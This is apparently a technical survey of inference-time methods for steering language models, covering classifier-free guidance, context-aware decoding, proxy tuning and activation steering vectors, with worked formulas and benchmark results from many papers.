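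The comparison with prompting is weak because the researchers used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. A score of 37% on a three-way choice is close to guessing. We cannot tell from these results whether SWAI would beat a well-written prompt given to a current assistant. On toxicity, an older method that uses two trained helper models produced the requested toxic text more often than SWAI (58% against 38%).

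The evidence that the scores themselves matter is much better. When An and colleagues shuffled the scores among tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they asked for elementary text but used the scores for advanced text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%, which a random disturbance of the logits would not cause.

A larger bias does not always strengthen the style. Accuracy on reading level rose from 64.7% with a bias of 1.0 to 84.5% with 1.5, then declined at 2.0 and 2.5. An and colleagues attribute the decline to words that suit the style but not the sentence. The extra predictability of a token-level method therefore applies to token scores, not to the style of the resulting text. SWAI also needs the 100 likeliest tokens and a new set of biases at every step, so an interface that accepts only one fixed list of biases per request cannot support it.

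### Contrasting a model with itself under two prompts

Unlike a fixed table of scores, the two-run formula behind the sliders in the previous section adapts to the current context, because the model recalculates the difference at every step. The formula is known as classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, and its multiplier (α in that section) is usually called the guidance weight, γ. Earlier image generators used a separate classifier to push a picture toward a label. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) removed the classifier by training a single network to work both with and without the label. Language models need no special training for this, because a program can leave out part of the prompt.

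Context-aware decoding applies the same formula to a document instead of an instruction. Its usual form is

z = (1 + α) × z_with − α × z_without

where z_with and z_without are the logits with and without the document, so this α is γ − 1. Ordinary generation with the document is γ = 1 or α = 0, and a published α of 1 is a guidance weight of 2. The difference in notation makes it easy to misread one paper's moderate setting as another's "off".

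The two papers that introduced these methods for text are now mainly of historical interest. In *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), Shi, Han and colleagues wanted models to follow a document even when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. They used an existing test set, in which other researchers had replaced the correct answer in each document with a random name, and counted how often a model gave the replacement. At a weight of 2, the rate for LLaMA 30B rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. The largest instruction-tuned model they tried, FLAN-T5 11B, already followed the documents well, and its rate rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%.

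In *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) found that the best weight depends on the task. For a chatbot told to answer in a certain manner, they contrasted that instruction with the model's default one. People judged that guided replies followed the instruction better in up to 75% of comparisons, with the peak at a weight of 3. From a weight of 4, replies became less relevant to the user's question. A small model writing code solved 11.0% of tasks without guidance, 11.8% at a weight of 1.1 and 8.6% at a weight of 2.

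Guidance roughly doubles the computation, because the model has to process each new token under both prompts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives the same figure for context-aware decoding. Sanchez and colleagues argued that the extra computation was justified, since a model with guidance often did about as well as an ordinary model twice its size. Guidance might therefore suit someone who is short of memory better than someone paying for computing time.

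More recent tests are less encouraging. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, used guidance to make models obey the developer's system prompt when a user's message conflicted with it. Guidance improved the scores of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most benchmarks, but it made little or no improvement after the researchers had trained the model further on pairs of obedient and disobedient replies. Guidance seems to help most when training hasn't already taught the model the desired behavior.

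In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested context-aware decoding at a weight of 2 on four open base models, using four ordinary question-answering sets and a fifth in which some documents were false. The table shows the average percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly. AdaCAD, a variant, chooses a weight between 1 and 2 at each step. According to *CoRect* (2026), it relies more on the document when the two predictions disagree.

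| Model | Ordinary generation (weight 1) | Context-aware decoding (weight 2) | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 35.4 | 13.2 | 32.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 36.6 | 16.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.0 | 13.4 | 41.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.2 | 28.0 | 42.3 |

This is almost the reverse of the 2023 result, in which Shi and colleagues found gains at the same weight even on ordinary questions with correct documents, where LLaMA 30B rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. Newer models do not fully explain the change, since Llama 2 also dates from 2023. The two teams may have prompted the models or cut off their answers differently, which matters a lot under exact-match scoring. Whatever the cause, a weight of 2 is not a safe default.

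### What goes wrong above a weight of 1

At a weight between 0 and 1, guidance mixes the model's two predictions. Above 1, it extrapolates beyond both and can produce something that neither prompt would. Suppose the model has given a complete answer, and the log-odds of continuing rather than stopping are −3 without the document and −1 with it. The model would stop 95% of the time without the document and 73% of the time with it. At a weight of 2, the log-odds become −3 + 2 × 2 = +1, and the model continues 73% of the time.

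Jiang and colleagues saw this in Llama 3 8B. Asked which country has the most pyramids, it answered "Sudan" at a weight of 0.75, but at a weight of 2 it went on to copy a sentence from the document. Exact-match scoring counts that as a wrong answer, so some of the losses in the table are less serious than they look. Qwen2.5, by contrast, stopped too soon, shortening "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander".

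Mistral produced rows of underscores and scraps of website text. Very rare tokens can cause this. If a junk token has a probability of one in a billion without the document and one in a million with it, each extra unit of weight multiplies its score by 1,000. At a weight of 3, it outscores a token that had a probability of 50% under both prompts. Mu and colleagues guarded against this by excluding tokens to which the model gave a low probability, which brought modest gains.

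Other designs have a similarly narrow range. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) contrasts a model with a weaker state of itself instead of with a second prompt. Converted to the scale used here, a weight of 1.8 lowered Ouro-1.4B's GSM8K score by 8 points, and a weight of 2 lowered it by 20. *Commitment Before Realization* (2026) studied guidance in masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks across a text rather than writing from left to right. It measured perplexity, which is higher when another language model predicts the text less well. On that paper's own scale, where 0 means no guidance, text was most fluent at 0.5, so a little guidance helped, but at 4 perplexity was 3.6 to 11.2 times the minimum.

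Even below 1, the weight can't gradually adjust a single factual answer. If the program always picks the most likely token, the answer stays the same until the weight reaches a threshold for that question, where the model switches from its own answer to the document's. For example, if the log-odds of its own answer over the document's are +2 without the document and −3 with it, the switch comes at a weight of 0.4. Across many questions, the share of answers that match the document rises steeply with the weight. As the weight rose from 0 to 0.75, Llama 3 8B went from 2% to 71% correct on questions where the document corrected a mistake, and from 92% to 18% where the document was false.

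No fixed weight can do well in both cases, so Jiang and colleagues let the program choose a weight at each step. The weight is above 1 when the model is more confident with the document and below 1 when it is more confident without it. When the documents were false, accuracy rose to between 16% and 33%, compared with 1% to 5% for ordinary generation, and average scores stayed level or improved. But confidence is a crude sign of truth, and the model still followed most of the false documents. The user also can no longer set the strength.

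## Shifting a large model with the difference between two small ones

Proxy tuning is similar to guidance, but it compares the scores of two other models instead of one model's scores under two prompts. Suppose a developer has a large model that only continues text and wants it to answer questions like an assistant, but she can't afford to train it or doesn't have its weights. She can train a small model instead, subtract its logits before training from its logits after training, and add the difference to the large model's logits at every step.

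### The formula and one worked step

shifted logits = large model's logits + α × (small tuned model's logits − small untuned model's logits)

In an example with a vocabulary of three tokens, the large model's logits are 2, 1 and 0. For the same text, the small model's logits are 1, 0 and 0 before training and 0, 1 and 0 after it, so the difference is −1, 1 and 0.

| α | Shifted logits | Probabilities |
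|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% |
| 1 | 1, 2, 0 | 24.5%, 66.5%, 9.0% |
| 2 | 0, 3, 0 | 4.5%, 90.9%, 4.5% |

Each unit of α moves the log-odds between the first two tokens by 2, so a program that always picks the most likely token would switch from the first to the second at α = 0.5. The third token's logit never changes, but its probability has halved by α = 2 because the second token takes up more of the total probability.

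Setting α = 1 adds exactly the change that training made to the small model's scores, so this value has a natural meaning, unlike the size of a logit bias. The method depends on whether training would have changed the large model's scores in the same way.

### From detoxification to proxy tuning

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced this formula in *DExperts* to make GPT-2 less toxic. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on online comments that people had marked as toxic (the "anti-expert") and another on clean comments (the "expert"), then added the difference between their scores to those of GPT-2 Large, with α = 2. With 25 continuations generated per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52% to 13%, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32, a modest loss of fluency. Around 650 comments and three minutes of training were enough for a large part of the effect.

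Subtraction helps because training teaches a model more than the intended behavior. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained experts on positive and negative movie reviews. The positive expert alone tended to turn every text toward movies. The negative expert had also learned to write about movies, so subtracting its scores removed much of this tendency and left the sentiment. The full formula made 94% of continuations positive on neutral prompts, compared with 80% for the positive expert alone, and lowered perplexity from 64 to 46.

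In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large one's to make the large model's text less repetitive and more coherent. They used no tuned model, and reasoned that small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones. Human judges preferred the results for coherence 2.6 times as often as those of ordinary top-p sampling.

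A raw difference can favor very rare tokens, as strong guidance does. In one of the paper's examples, the junk token "NetMessage" had the largest difference of any token, although the large model gave it a probability of only 3 in a billion. A raw difference can also undervalue obvious tokens. Both models gave the correct ending of "unicorn" a probability of 99%, so its difference was almost zero. To deal with both problems, Li and colleagues considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's most likely token. *DExperts* similarly discards the large model's unlikely tokens before adding anything. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) still uses contrastive decoding with the cut-off, and writes it as (1 + β) × large − β × small, the same form as the guidance formula.

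Emulated fine-tuning came next and supplied a theory. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, started from the fact that any tuned model is equivalent to its untuned version plus a reward for each answer:

reward(answer) = ln(probability under the tuned model / probability under the untuned model)

They then took the reward from a small pair of models and applied it to a large untuned model:

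new probability of an answer ∝ large model's probability × exp(reward from the small pair)

This has the same form as the ideal correction behind the learned bias vector in the previous section and is just as impractical to calculate exactly. Mitchell and colleagues therefore apply the ratio one token at a time, which gives the formula at the start of this section with α = 1. This shortcut leaves out how a token affects the rewards available later in the answer. If the large model and the small untuned model were identical, the omission would cause no error, because the later ratios would average exactly 1 whichever token came next. The error grows as the two models' probabilities for the rest of the answer diverge.

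Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted to know what a model learns at each stage of training. They tested combinations of models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families on two sets of 256 prompts and had GPT-4 judge the responses. Using a larger untuned model mostly improved factual accuracy, while tuning at a larger scale mostly improved helpfulness. Combining a large untuned model with the difference between a small model's tuned and untuned versions achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from replacing the small tuned model with the large tuned one.

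### How close it comes to direct tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) gave the method its present name in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and tested it on standard benchmarks. They took the difference between the logits of Llama 2 7B Chat and those of the untuned Llama 2 7B, and added it to the logits of the untuned Llama 2 70B at α = 1. They compared the result with Meta's own 70B chat model, which was tuned directly.

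| Test | 70B untuned | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, open-ended requests (% wins against an older model) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, school word problems (% correct) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic; lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (% correct) | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, free answers (% true and informative) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

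Proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned 70B model, on average over the five tests. The free-form answers on TruthfulQA raise this average, because proxy tuning beat direct tuning there and so closed 121% of the gap. On GSM it closed 53%.

The untuned 70B model is also a very weak starting point, since it can barely follow a request. By the same measure, the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap. For a developer who already has that small chat model, adding the large untuned one through proxy tuning does make use of the large model's knowledge, but it covers only part of the remaining distance to the directly tuned 70B chat model: 70% on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM, which tests arithmetic, and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA.

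The large model contributed more when Liu and colleagues trained the small model on a single task. With a 7B model trained on GSM problems, the proxy-tuned 70B model solved 53.9%, compared with 40.6% for the small model alone and 67.9% for a 70B model trained directly. On TriviaQA, proxy tuning scored 62.7%, almost the same as the 63.1% from direct training. The proxy-tuned models also used the GSM solution format, ending over 99.7% of their GSM solutions with four hash signs and the answer, although only the small model had trained on that format.

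On code, the small expert alone, a 7B version of Code Llama that Meta had trained further on large amounts of code, often did as well as the steered large model or better. The scores measure how often at least one of ten attempts passed the tests.

| Model | CodexEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B code model alone | 68.9 | 53.6 |
| 13B proxy-tuned | 65.7 | 42.8 |
| 70B proxy-tuned | 70.7 | 50.6 |
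| 70B code model, directly tuned | 89.2 | 67.6 |

In three of the four comparisons, the small tuned model performed better alone than in combination with the larger model. Liu and colleagues suggest an explanation by rearranging the formula. At α = 1, the formula equals the small tuned model's logits plus the difference between the logits of the large and small untuned models. This difference represents what a model gains from general training at a larger scale, which may add little to a small model that already specializes in Python.

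Proxy tuning leaves most of the large model's token choices unchanged. With Llama 2 13B, it changed the most likely token at 13.5% to 24.6% of positions, depending on the test, and most often near the start of a reply. In worked arithmetic, it raised the probability of the chosen tokens by an average of 13 percentage points to the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up the calculation, and 6 to the right, where only one answer is correct. This agrees with the finding from emulated fine-tuning that tuning changes a model's way of responding more than its knowledge.

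### What α turns up

In their 2021 sentiment experiments, Liu and colleagues tried values of α from −3.4 to 3.4. Positivity rose and fell with α, and fluency gradually declined as α moved further from zero. They chose ±3.2 because larger magnitudes reduced fluency further with little additional change in sentiment. For toxicity they used 2.0, so a value that works well for one pair of experts may not suit another.

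The 2024 team varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness rose throughout, but informativeness peaked at 0.4 and then declined, probably because chat tuning had also taught the small model to decline questions. "I cannot provide" was among the phrases that proxy tuning promoted most, and a refusal contains no false claims. Here α scales every difference between the chat model and its untuned version, including the tendency to refuse. A developer who wants only the truthfulness needs a different pair of small models, one of them tuned on data that changes truthfulness and as little else as possible.

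This method can also combine the differences from several pairs. Mitchell and colleagues mixed the difference from a model tuned for helpfulness with the difference from a model tuned for harmlessness, and changed the balance between them without further training.

### When the small models' difference misleads

A difference that suits the small model can make the large one less accurate. The clearest example is in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which used plain proxy tuning as a baseline. On a test of choosing which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, the untuned Qwen3-14B scored 96.4% and the fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 97.4%. The proxy-tuned combination scored 86.2%, lower than either model alone.

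Xie and colleagues do not explain this drop, but one could arise if the small model has a bias that the large model lacks. Suppose the small untuned model favors option B by 3 units of log-odds for no good reason, and training removes that bias. The difference between the tuned and untuned small models then adds 3 units toward option A on every question. This gives the large model the opposite bias, so it answers A whenever it originally preferred B by less than 3 units.

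The difference also doesn't reflect how confident the small tuned model is. If training raises a token's probability from 0.1% to 1%, its log-probability rises by 2.3, the same increase as from 9% to 90%. The push on the large model is therefore the same size in both cases, even though the tuned model is very unsure in the first and nearly certain in the second. *CoGate* (2026), a method for writing more secure code with two models, treats this as a weakness of the whole family of methods and makes the expert's influence depend on its confidence.

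Proxy tuning can't transfer a skill that the small model failed to learn. On six harder datasets, Xie and colleagues found that plain proxy tuning of Llama 2 13B averaged 69.3%, slightly below the 70.0% that the fine-tuned 7B model scored alone.

### Training the small model for its role

In plain proxy tuning, the small model learns to answer well by itself. In use, however, its scores are only one of three terms in a sum. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *CPT* (short for Consistent Proxy Tuning), removed this mismatch by training the small model on the sum. At each training step, the program calculates

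combined logits = logits of the small model in training + α × (large model's logits − small untuned model's logits)

and adjusts the small model so that the combined logits give the right answer. The other two models stay frozen. The small model no longer has to learn what the large one already does well, and it can learn to offset the large one's mistakes.

With Llama 2 7B as the small model and 13B as the large one, average accuracy on six datasets rose from 70.6% with plain proxy tuning to 73.0%. The tuned 7B model alone also averaged 70.6%, and it beat plain proxy tuning on three of the six datasets. Training the 13B model directly with a low-rank adapter gave 76.5%.

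In Consistent Proxy Tuning, α multiplies the difference due to model size, whereas in proxy tuning it multiplies the difference due to training. At α = 0, Consistent Proxy Tuning therefore yields the small tuned model alone, and proxy tuning yields the large untuned one. The two formulas are the same at α = 1. Above 1, proxy tuning exaggerates the effect of training, while Consistent Proxy Tuning exaggerates the advantage of size.

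This second setting works badly when it is changed after training. He and colleagues tested a small model trained with α = 0.2 on a set of difficult science questions. It scored about 55% when used at 0.8, but 32% at 2.0. A model trained at 2.0 scored about 58% when used at that value. They recommend using the same value for training and use, for example 1.2. A user who varied the strength freely would lose much of the benefit of matching the two.

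Consistent Proxy Tuning also needs the large model's scores for every training example, which is expensive if a provider charges for each request. Xie and colleagues request scores for only about 1% of the examples, choosing ones that differ from one another. They then fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts values from similar known cases and estimates its own uncertainty. Its predictions replace the large model's scores during training, except where the uncertainty is high and the program queries the large model instead.

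The table gives average accuracy on eleven classification and question-answering datasets. The large models are Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B v0.2, Qwen3-14B and a 32B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. The small model paired with Mistral 7B v0.2 is an earlier 7B version, so the two are the same size.

| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, untuned | 55.9 | 77.2 | 84.9 | 79.3 |
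| Small model alone, fully tuned | 85.3 | 87.5 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| Plain proxy tuning | 84.9 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Consistent Proxy Tuning | 86.4 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 92.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | 86.9 | 87.2 | 92.1 | 92.5 |

The Gaussian process matched Consistent Proxy Tuning with 1.4% to 1.6% of the requests during training, but it still needs the large model's scores for every new question. Plain proxy tuning scored below the fully tuned small model in all four families, and for Qwen3 it scored below even the untuned large model. The early results with Llama 2 looked better partly because the untuned model did so poorly on these tasks that almost any shift would help. Newer models do better untuned, so a shift can more easily make them worse. The two improved methods beat the small model by at most about two points, and for Mistral they did not beat it at all.

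### Models with different vocabularies

The formula subtracts one model's score for a token from another's score for the same token, so all three models need the same vocabulary. This usually restricts a developer to a single family of models. If the family has no suitably tuned small model, the developer has to train one.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction for most open models. Its program converts each model's token scores into probabilities for the next byte, the unit in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, and a byte has 256 possible values, which are the same for every model. To find the probability that the next letter is "h", the program lists the ways the model's tokenizer could have divided the text so far, including those whose last token runs past the end of the text. It then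 adds up the probabilities of those that continue with "h". The list stays short because only the last few bytes could be divided into tokens in more than one way.

Hayase and colleagues used this to shift the untuned Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1B models from OLMo 2, an unrelated family with a different tokenizer. On GSM8K, the combination solved 76.6% of problems, compared with 55.3% for Llama and 51.9% for the small tuned model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 59.5%, compared with 27.8% for Llama and 35.2% for the small tuned model. Llama's MMLU score is close to guessing among four options, so much of that gain probably came from reasoning toward an answer in the expected form and not from new knowledge. Still, the combination beat both of its parts by more than 20 points on each test, a far larger margin than in most of the experiments above.

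Generating text this way takes more steps, because the program now produces one byte at a time and an English token averages about 4.5 characters.

### Cost per token

Generating each token requires running the large model and both small models once each. Computation grows roughly with the number of weights, so adding two 7B models increases it by about 20% for a 70B model and roughly doubles it for a 13B model. Liu and colleagues measured larger slowdowns, of about 1.5 times at 70B and 2.4 times at 13B, because their program ran the models one after another. A trial version that ran them simultaneously on three GPUs took about as long as a directly tuned model. Together, the two small models also take up 28 gigabytes of memory.

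Speculative decoding can recover some of the lost time. The small tuned model drafts several tokens, and the full combination then checks them all at once. Since the two agree at most positions, most of the drafted tokens are kept. Mitchell and colleagues sped up generation by nearly 2.5 times this way without changing the distribution of the text.

Proxy tuning saves time during training. On the same hardware, Liu and colleagues needed 30 hours to train a 7B model fully on TriviaQA and 459 hours to train a low-rank adapter for the 70B model. But the adapter scored higher than proxy tuning, with 75.3% against 62.7% on TriviaQA and 63.0% against 53.9% on GSM. Someone who has the weights and expects heavy use is probably better off training the adapter, since it has to be trained only once. Proxy tuning makes more sense for a short trial, or for applying one pair of small models to several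 large ones.

### On closed models

Users can't add their own adapter to a model whose weights are private. Liu and colleagues tested proxy tuning on GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, to see if they could update it with recent news. OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, so they used multiple-choice questions and shifted the scores of the four tokens A, B, C and D. For the expert, they trained Llama 2 7B further on articles retrieved for these same questions, which is much easier than keeping up with the news in general.

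The expert's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 37.2%. When the researchers added the difference to GPT-3.5, its accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, or about 80 more correct answers on some 3,500 questions. The gain is small, but the difference between the two Llama models was useful even though both were much less accurate than GPT-3.5.

The GPT-3.5 test could not extend to longer text because choosing a second token would have required the model to continue from the first, and the interface always started a new reply. The interface also returned only a short list of token scores, but this was a lesser problem. In 2021, *DExperts* steered a small version of GPT-3 using only the top 100 log-probabilities, through an older interface that could continue any text. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52% to 11%, about the same as for GPT-2 with access to every score.

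Xie and colleagues ran a similar one-word test on Qwen-Plus, a closed model from Alibaba that returned five log-probabilities. The model had to answer yes or no to whether one sentence follows from another. Combining it with a small model, a tuned Qwen3-14B, raised accuracy on 275 examples from 90.9% to 93.5%, or seven more correct answers. The small model alone scored 92.4%, three correct answers fewer than the combination. Training took only 31 requests to the closed model. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

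On today's closed models, proxy tuning of one-word answers would work only where the provider still returns log-probabilities or accepts a logit bias. For GPT-6, log-probabilities are available, at best, from the models that can run with reasoning off. With a logit bias, the developer would send the small models' differences for A, B, C and D, and the provider's software would add them to the large model's logits. This would not work for longer replies, because the differences change at every token while each request takes one fixed list of biases. Sending a new request for each token would require the model to continue a partly written reply, and Anthropic and Google now reject such requests. In practice, proxy tuning of whole replies works only on open models, or when a provider chooses to run it on its own servers.

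## Adding a direction to a model's activations

A program adds a steering vector to the residual stream partway through a model's layers, before the model computes the scores that proxy tuning changes. Someone who wants more formal replies from an open model can build such a vector in minutes from example sentences, without a second model or a training run. This requires access to the model's activations, and the resulting vector depends heavily on the examples and on the method used to turn them into a direction.

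### A formality vector, step by step

The standard way to construct a direction is to take a difference of means. For formality, a researcher might write 100 pairs of texts on many subjects, each pair with the same content but different formality, such as "Could you please confirm the time of the meeting?" and "hey what time's the meeting".

The researcher then runs the model on each text and records the residual stream at one layer. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) added a vector for the topic of weddings at a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, an older 48-layer model. The vector had an effect even at the first layer and worked best at layer 6, where over 90% of continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it. It became less effective at later layers. They recommend the middle layers in general, although layer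 6 of 48 is rather early. The safest approach is to compare several layers on prompts that were not used to build the vector.

She also has to choose a token position. The stream at each position can reflect only the text up to that point, so only the last token's stream can reflect the whole text. But that stream also depends on the token itself. If the formal examples end in a question mark and the casual ones don't, part of the vector will represent punctuation. To avoid this, she can end every text the same way or average the stream over all the tokens in each text. Averaging suits formality because formality is spread over the whole sentence.

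The vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = average stream over the formal texts − average stream over the informal texts

Here is an example with two pairs and a stream of only three numbers:

| Text | Formal | Informal |
|---|---|---|
| About a meeting | 4, 3, 1 | 4, 1, 0 |
| About a refund | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 2 |
| Average | 2, 2.5, 1 | 2, 0.5, 1 |

Subtracting the averages gives v = (0, 2, 0). The first number depends on the subject, which is the same within each pair, so it cancels. The third differs within each pair, but in opposite directions from one pair to another, so it averages out. In real data, chance differences like this shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, so 100 pairs leave about a tenth as much noise as one. Systematic differences don't shrink. If the formal text is longer in every pair, the vector will also push toward longer replies.

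While the model writes a reply, the program adds the vector at the chosen layer for each generated token:

h ← h + α × v

With α = 0.5, a stream of (1, 0, 3) becomes (1, 1, 3). With α = −0.5, the original stream becomes (1, −1, 3), which should make the reply more casual.

Adding the direction at one token also affects later tokens. Attention at later positions uses information computed from the altered activations, and each formal word the model writes makes more formal words likely. The model therefore does not return to its usual style immediately if α is set to zero halfway through a reply.

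The strength of the steering depends on both α and the length of the vector v, so doubling v and halving α gives the same result. Some researchers rescale v to length 1 first and others do not, so an α of 4 in one paper can be a weaker push than an α of 1 in another.

### Other ways to find the direction

Turner and colleagues' method, Activation Addition, uses a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The program pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, records the residual stream at every position in each, and subtracts one recording from the other to get one vector per token position. It then multiplies these vectors by a strength and adds them to the stream at a few positions in the user's prompt. It adds nothing at the tokens the model then writes, so the vectors affect those tokens only through attention.

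For formality, the pair could be "Formal" and "Casual". Building the vector takes seconds, so a researcher can try dozens of ideas in an afternoon. But with only one pair, differences unrelated to formality don't average out, so the vector contains those too, perhaps including the link between "casual" and clothes.

Turner and colleagues used the method to make text less toxic, with modest results. On OPT 6.7B, a model from Meta, the average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of disfluency rose from 8.9 to 13.8. On the newer Llama 3 8B, toxicity fell only from 0.114 to 0.108, with little loss of fluency.

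Contrastive Activation Addition, which Nina Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses many pairs of texts. The texts in each pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer letter at the end. A question might offer a formal reply as A and a casual one as B. The program records the residual stream at the letter, averages the differences between the paired texts over all the questions, and adds the result at every position after the user's prompt. If the formal option is A in half the questions and B in the other half, the difference between the letters themselves cancels in the average. This makes the comparison much cleaner than one between two loosely matched sentences. However, the vector comes from a model choosing a formal reply, so the researcher has to check that it also makes the model write formally.

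Principal component analysis starts from the same pairs but finds the direction along which the differences vary most. Zou and colleagues included it in 2023 among the techniques they called representation engineering. It can produce a very different direction from averaging. Suppose the formal and informal texts in four pairs differ by (1, 3), (1, −3), (1, 3) and (1, −3), where the first number is formality and the second is length. The average difference is (1, 0), which is pure formality, but the direction of greatest variation is (0, 1), which is pure length. When formality dominates the differences, the two methods nearly agree. Principal component analysis also leaves the sign of the direction undetermined, so the researcher has to check which way is formal.

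A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder, the type of network behind Goodfire's hosted service, doesn't have to write pairs for each behavior. They search the autoencoder's features for one that responds to formal writing. But training the autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and it may have no feature for formality or several that each cover part of it.

A model may already contain usable directions. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used these vectors from open models for steering. They picked the neurons with a Claude agent or a simple similarity search, and found that the vectors steered about as well as trained methods.

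Gradient descent can optimize a steering vector directly for the desired output. The program starts with some vector, calculates the probability that the steered model assigns to a set of formal replies, and adjusts the vector's numbers to raise that probability. It repeats this many times while the model's weights stay frozen. Turner and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which Subramani and colleagues learned a separate vector for each sentence and got a frozen model to reproduce the sentences almost perfectly.

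That power makes a learned vector hard to interpret. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) learned a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt also learned pairs of vectors that each steer well toward one task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated one. The hypothesis is the common assumption that each concept corresponds to a direction. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so the results don't show how often an ordinary formality vector would have unexpected effects. But they do show that we can't conclude a direction represents formality inside the model just because adding it makes the text formal.

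### Steering the last hidden state toward a reward

All the vectors so far enter the stream with layers still to come. A program can also add a vector u after the last layer, just before the model multiplies the stream h by its output matrix W to get the logits:

W(h + u) = Wh + Wu

At this point, adding the vector only shifts the token scores. If u were the same at every step, Wu would add a fixed bias to each token's logit, like the biases Cohen and colleagues learned, but defined by far fewer numbers. No later layer can adapt the shift to the context, and the shift affects the rest of the reply only through the token the program samples.

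Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, get round the lack of context by using a different vector at each position of the reply, and they work these vectors out afresh for every prompt. The user supplies a reward, which can come from any outside scorer that reads text, such as a program that rates formality. The method then works in rounds:

1. Start with every vector at zero and generate a batch of replies.
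2. Score each reply and compare it with the average of the others in the batch.
3. At each position, move the vector so as to raise the tokens that better replies used there and lower those that worse replies used.
4. Shrink the vectors according to a penalty, then generate the next batch with the new ones.

At the end, the program returns the best reply from all rounds. It needs to calculate gradients only through the output matrix, not through the layers.

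The penalty is the paper's main idea. A long vector isn't necessarily disruptive, since one that raised all the logits equally would leave the token probabilities unchanged. Entesari and colleagues therefore set each vector's penalty to half the variance of its logit shifts, weighted by the tokens' original probabilities. For small shifts, this nearly equals the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Raising one logit by 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.005 if the token had a probability of 50%, but only 0.0002 if it had 1%.

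The paper compares the method with best-of-N, which generates the same number of ordinary replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. Both methods generated 256 replies per prompt for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the larger ones. On open-ended requests, Gemma 3 4B's average reward was 9.56 with the method, compared with 9.10 with best-of-N. On programming problems, its code passed 76.1% of tests, compared with 73.9% with best-of-N. The paper counts the method as having the highest reward in six of seven comparisons, but one of the six is a tie with best-of-N, at 73.3% for Llama 3 8B on code.

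The penalty clearly limited the disturbance. On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the total KL divergence was 47.5 with the penalty and 162.2 without it, and the reward was slightly higher with it (9.60 against 9.31). For the open-ended requests, however, the model that guided the search also graded the final replies, so some of the gain may reflect quirks in that model's grading.

This method searches for one good reply more than it builds a steering vector. A company that wanted to answer a thousand customers formally would have to run it a thousand times, generating hundreds of drafts each time.

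### When a weight edit is really a steering vector

Adding the same vector at every token is equivalent to changing a bias, a constant that some layers add to their output. Turner and colleagues accordingly describe their vectors as "virtual bias terms". Other weight changes have effects that vary with the text. If a matrix multiplies its input a, changing the matrix by ΔW adds

ΔW a = ΔW ā + ΔW (a − ā)

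to the output, where ā is the average input. The term with ā alone is the same for every token, so it is an ordinary steering vector. No fixed vector can reproduce the other term. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* works out when steering can replicate fine-tuning, using an equivalence that holds for small changes, and identifies the output of a whole layer as a particularly good place to add the vector.

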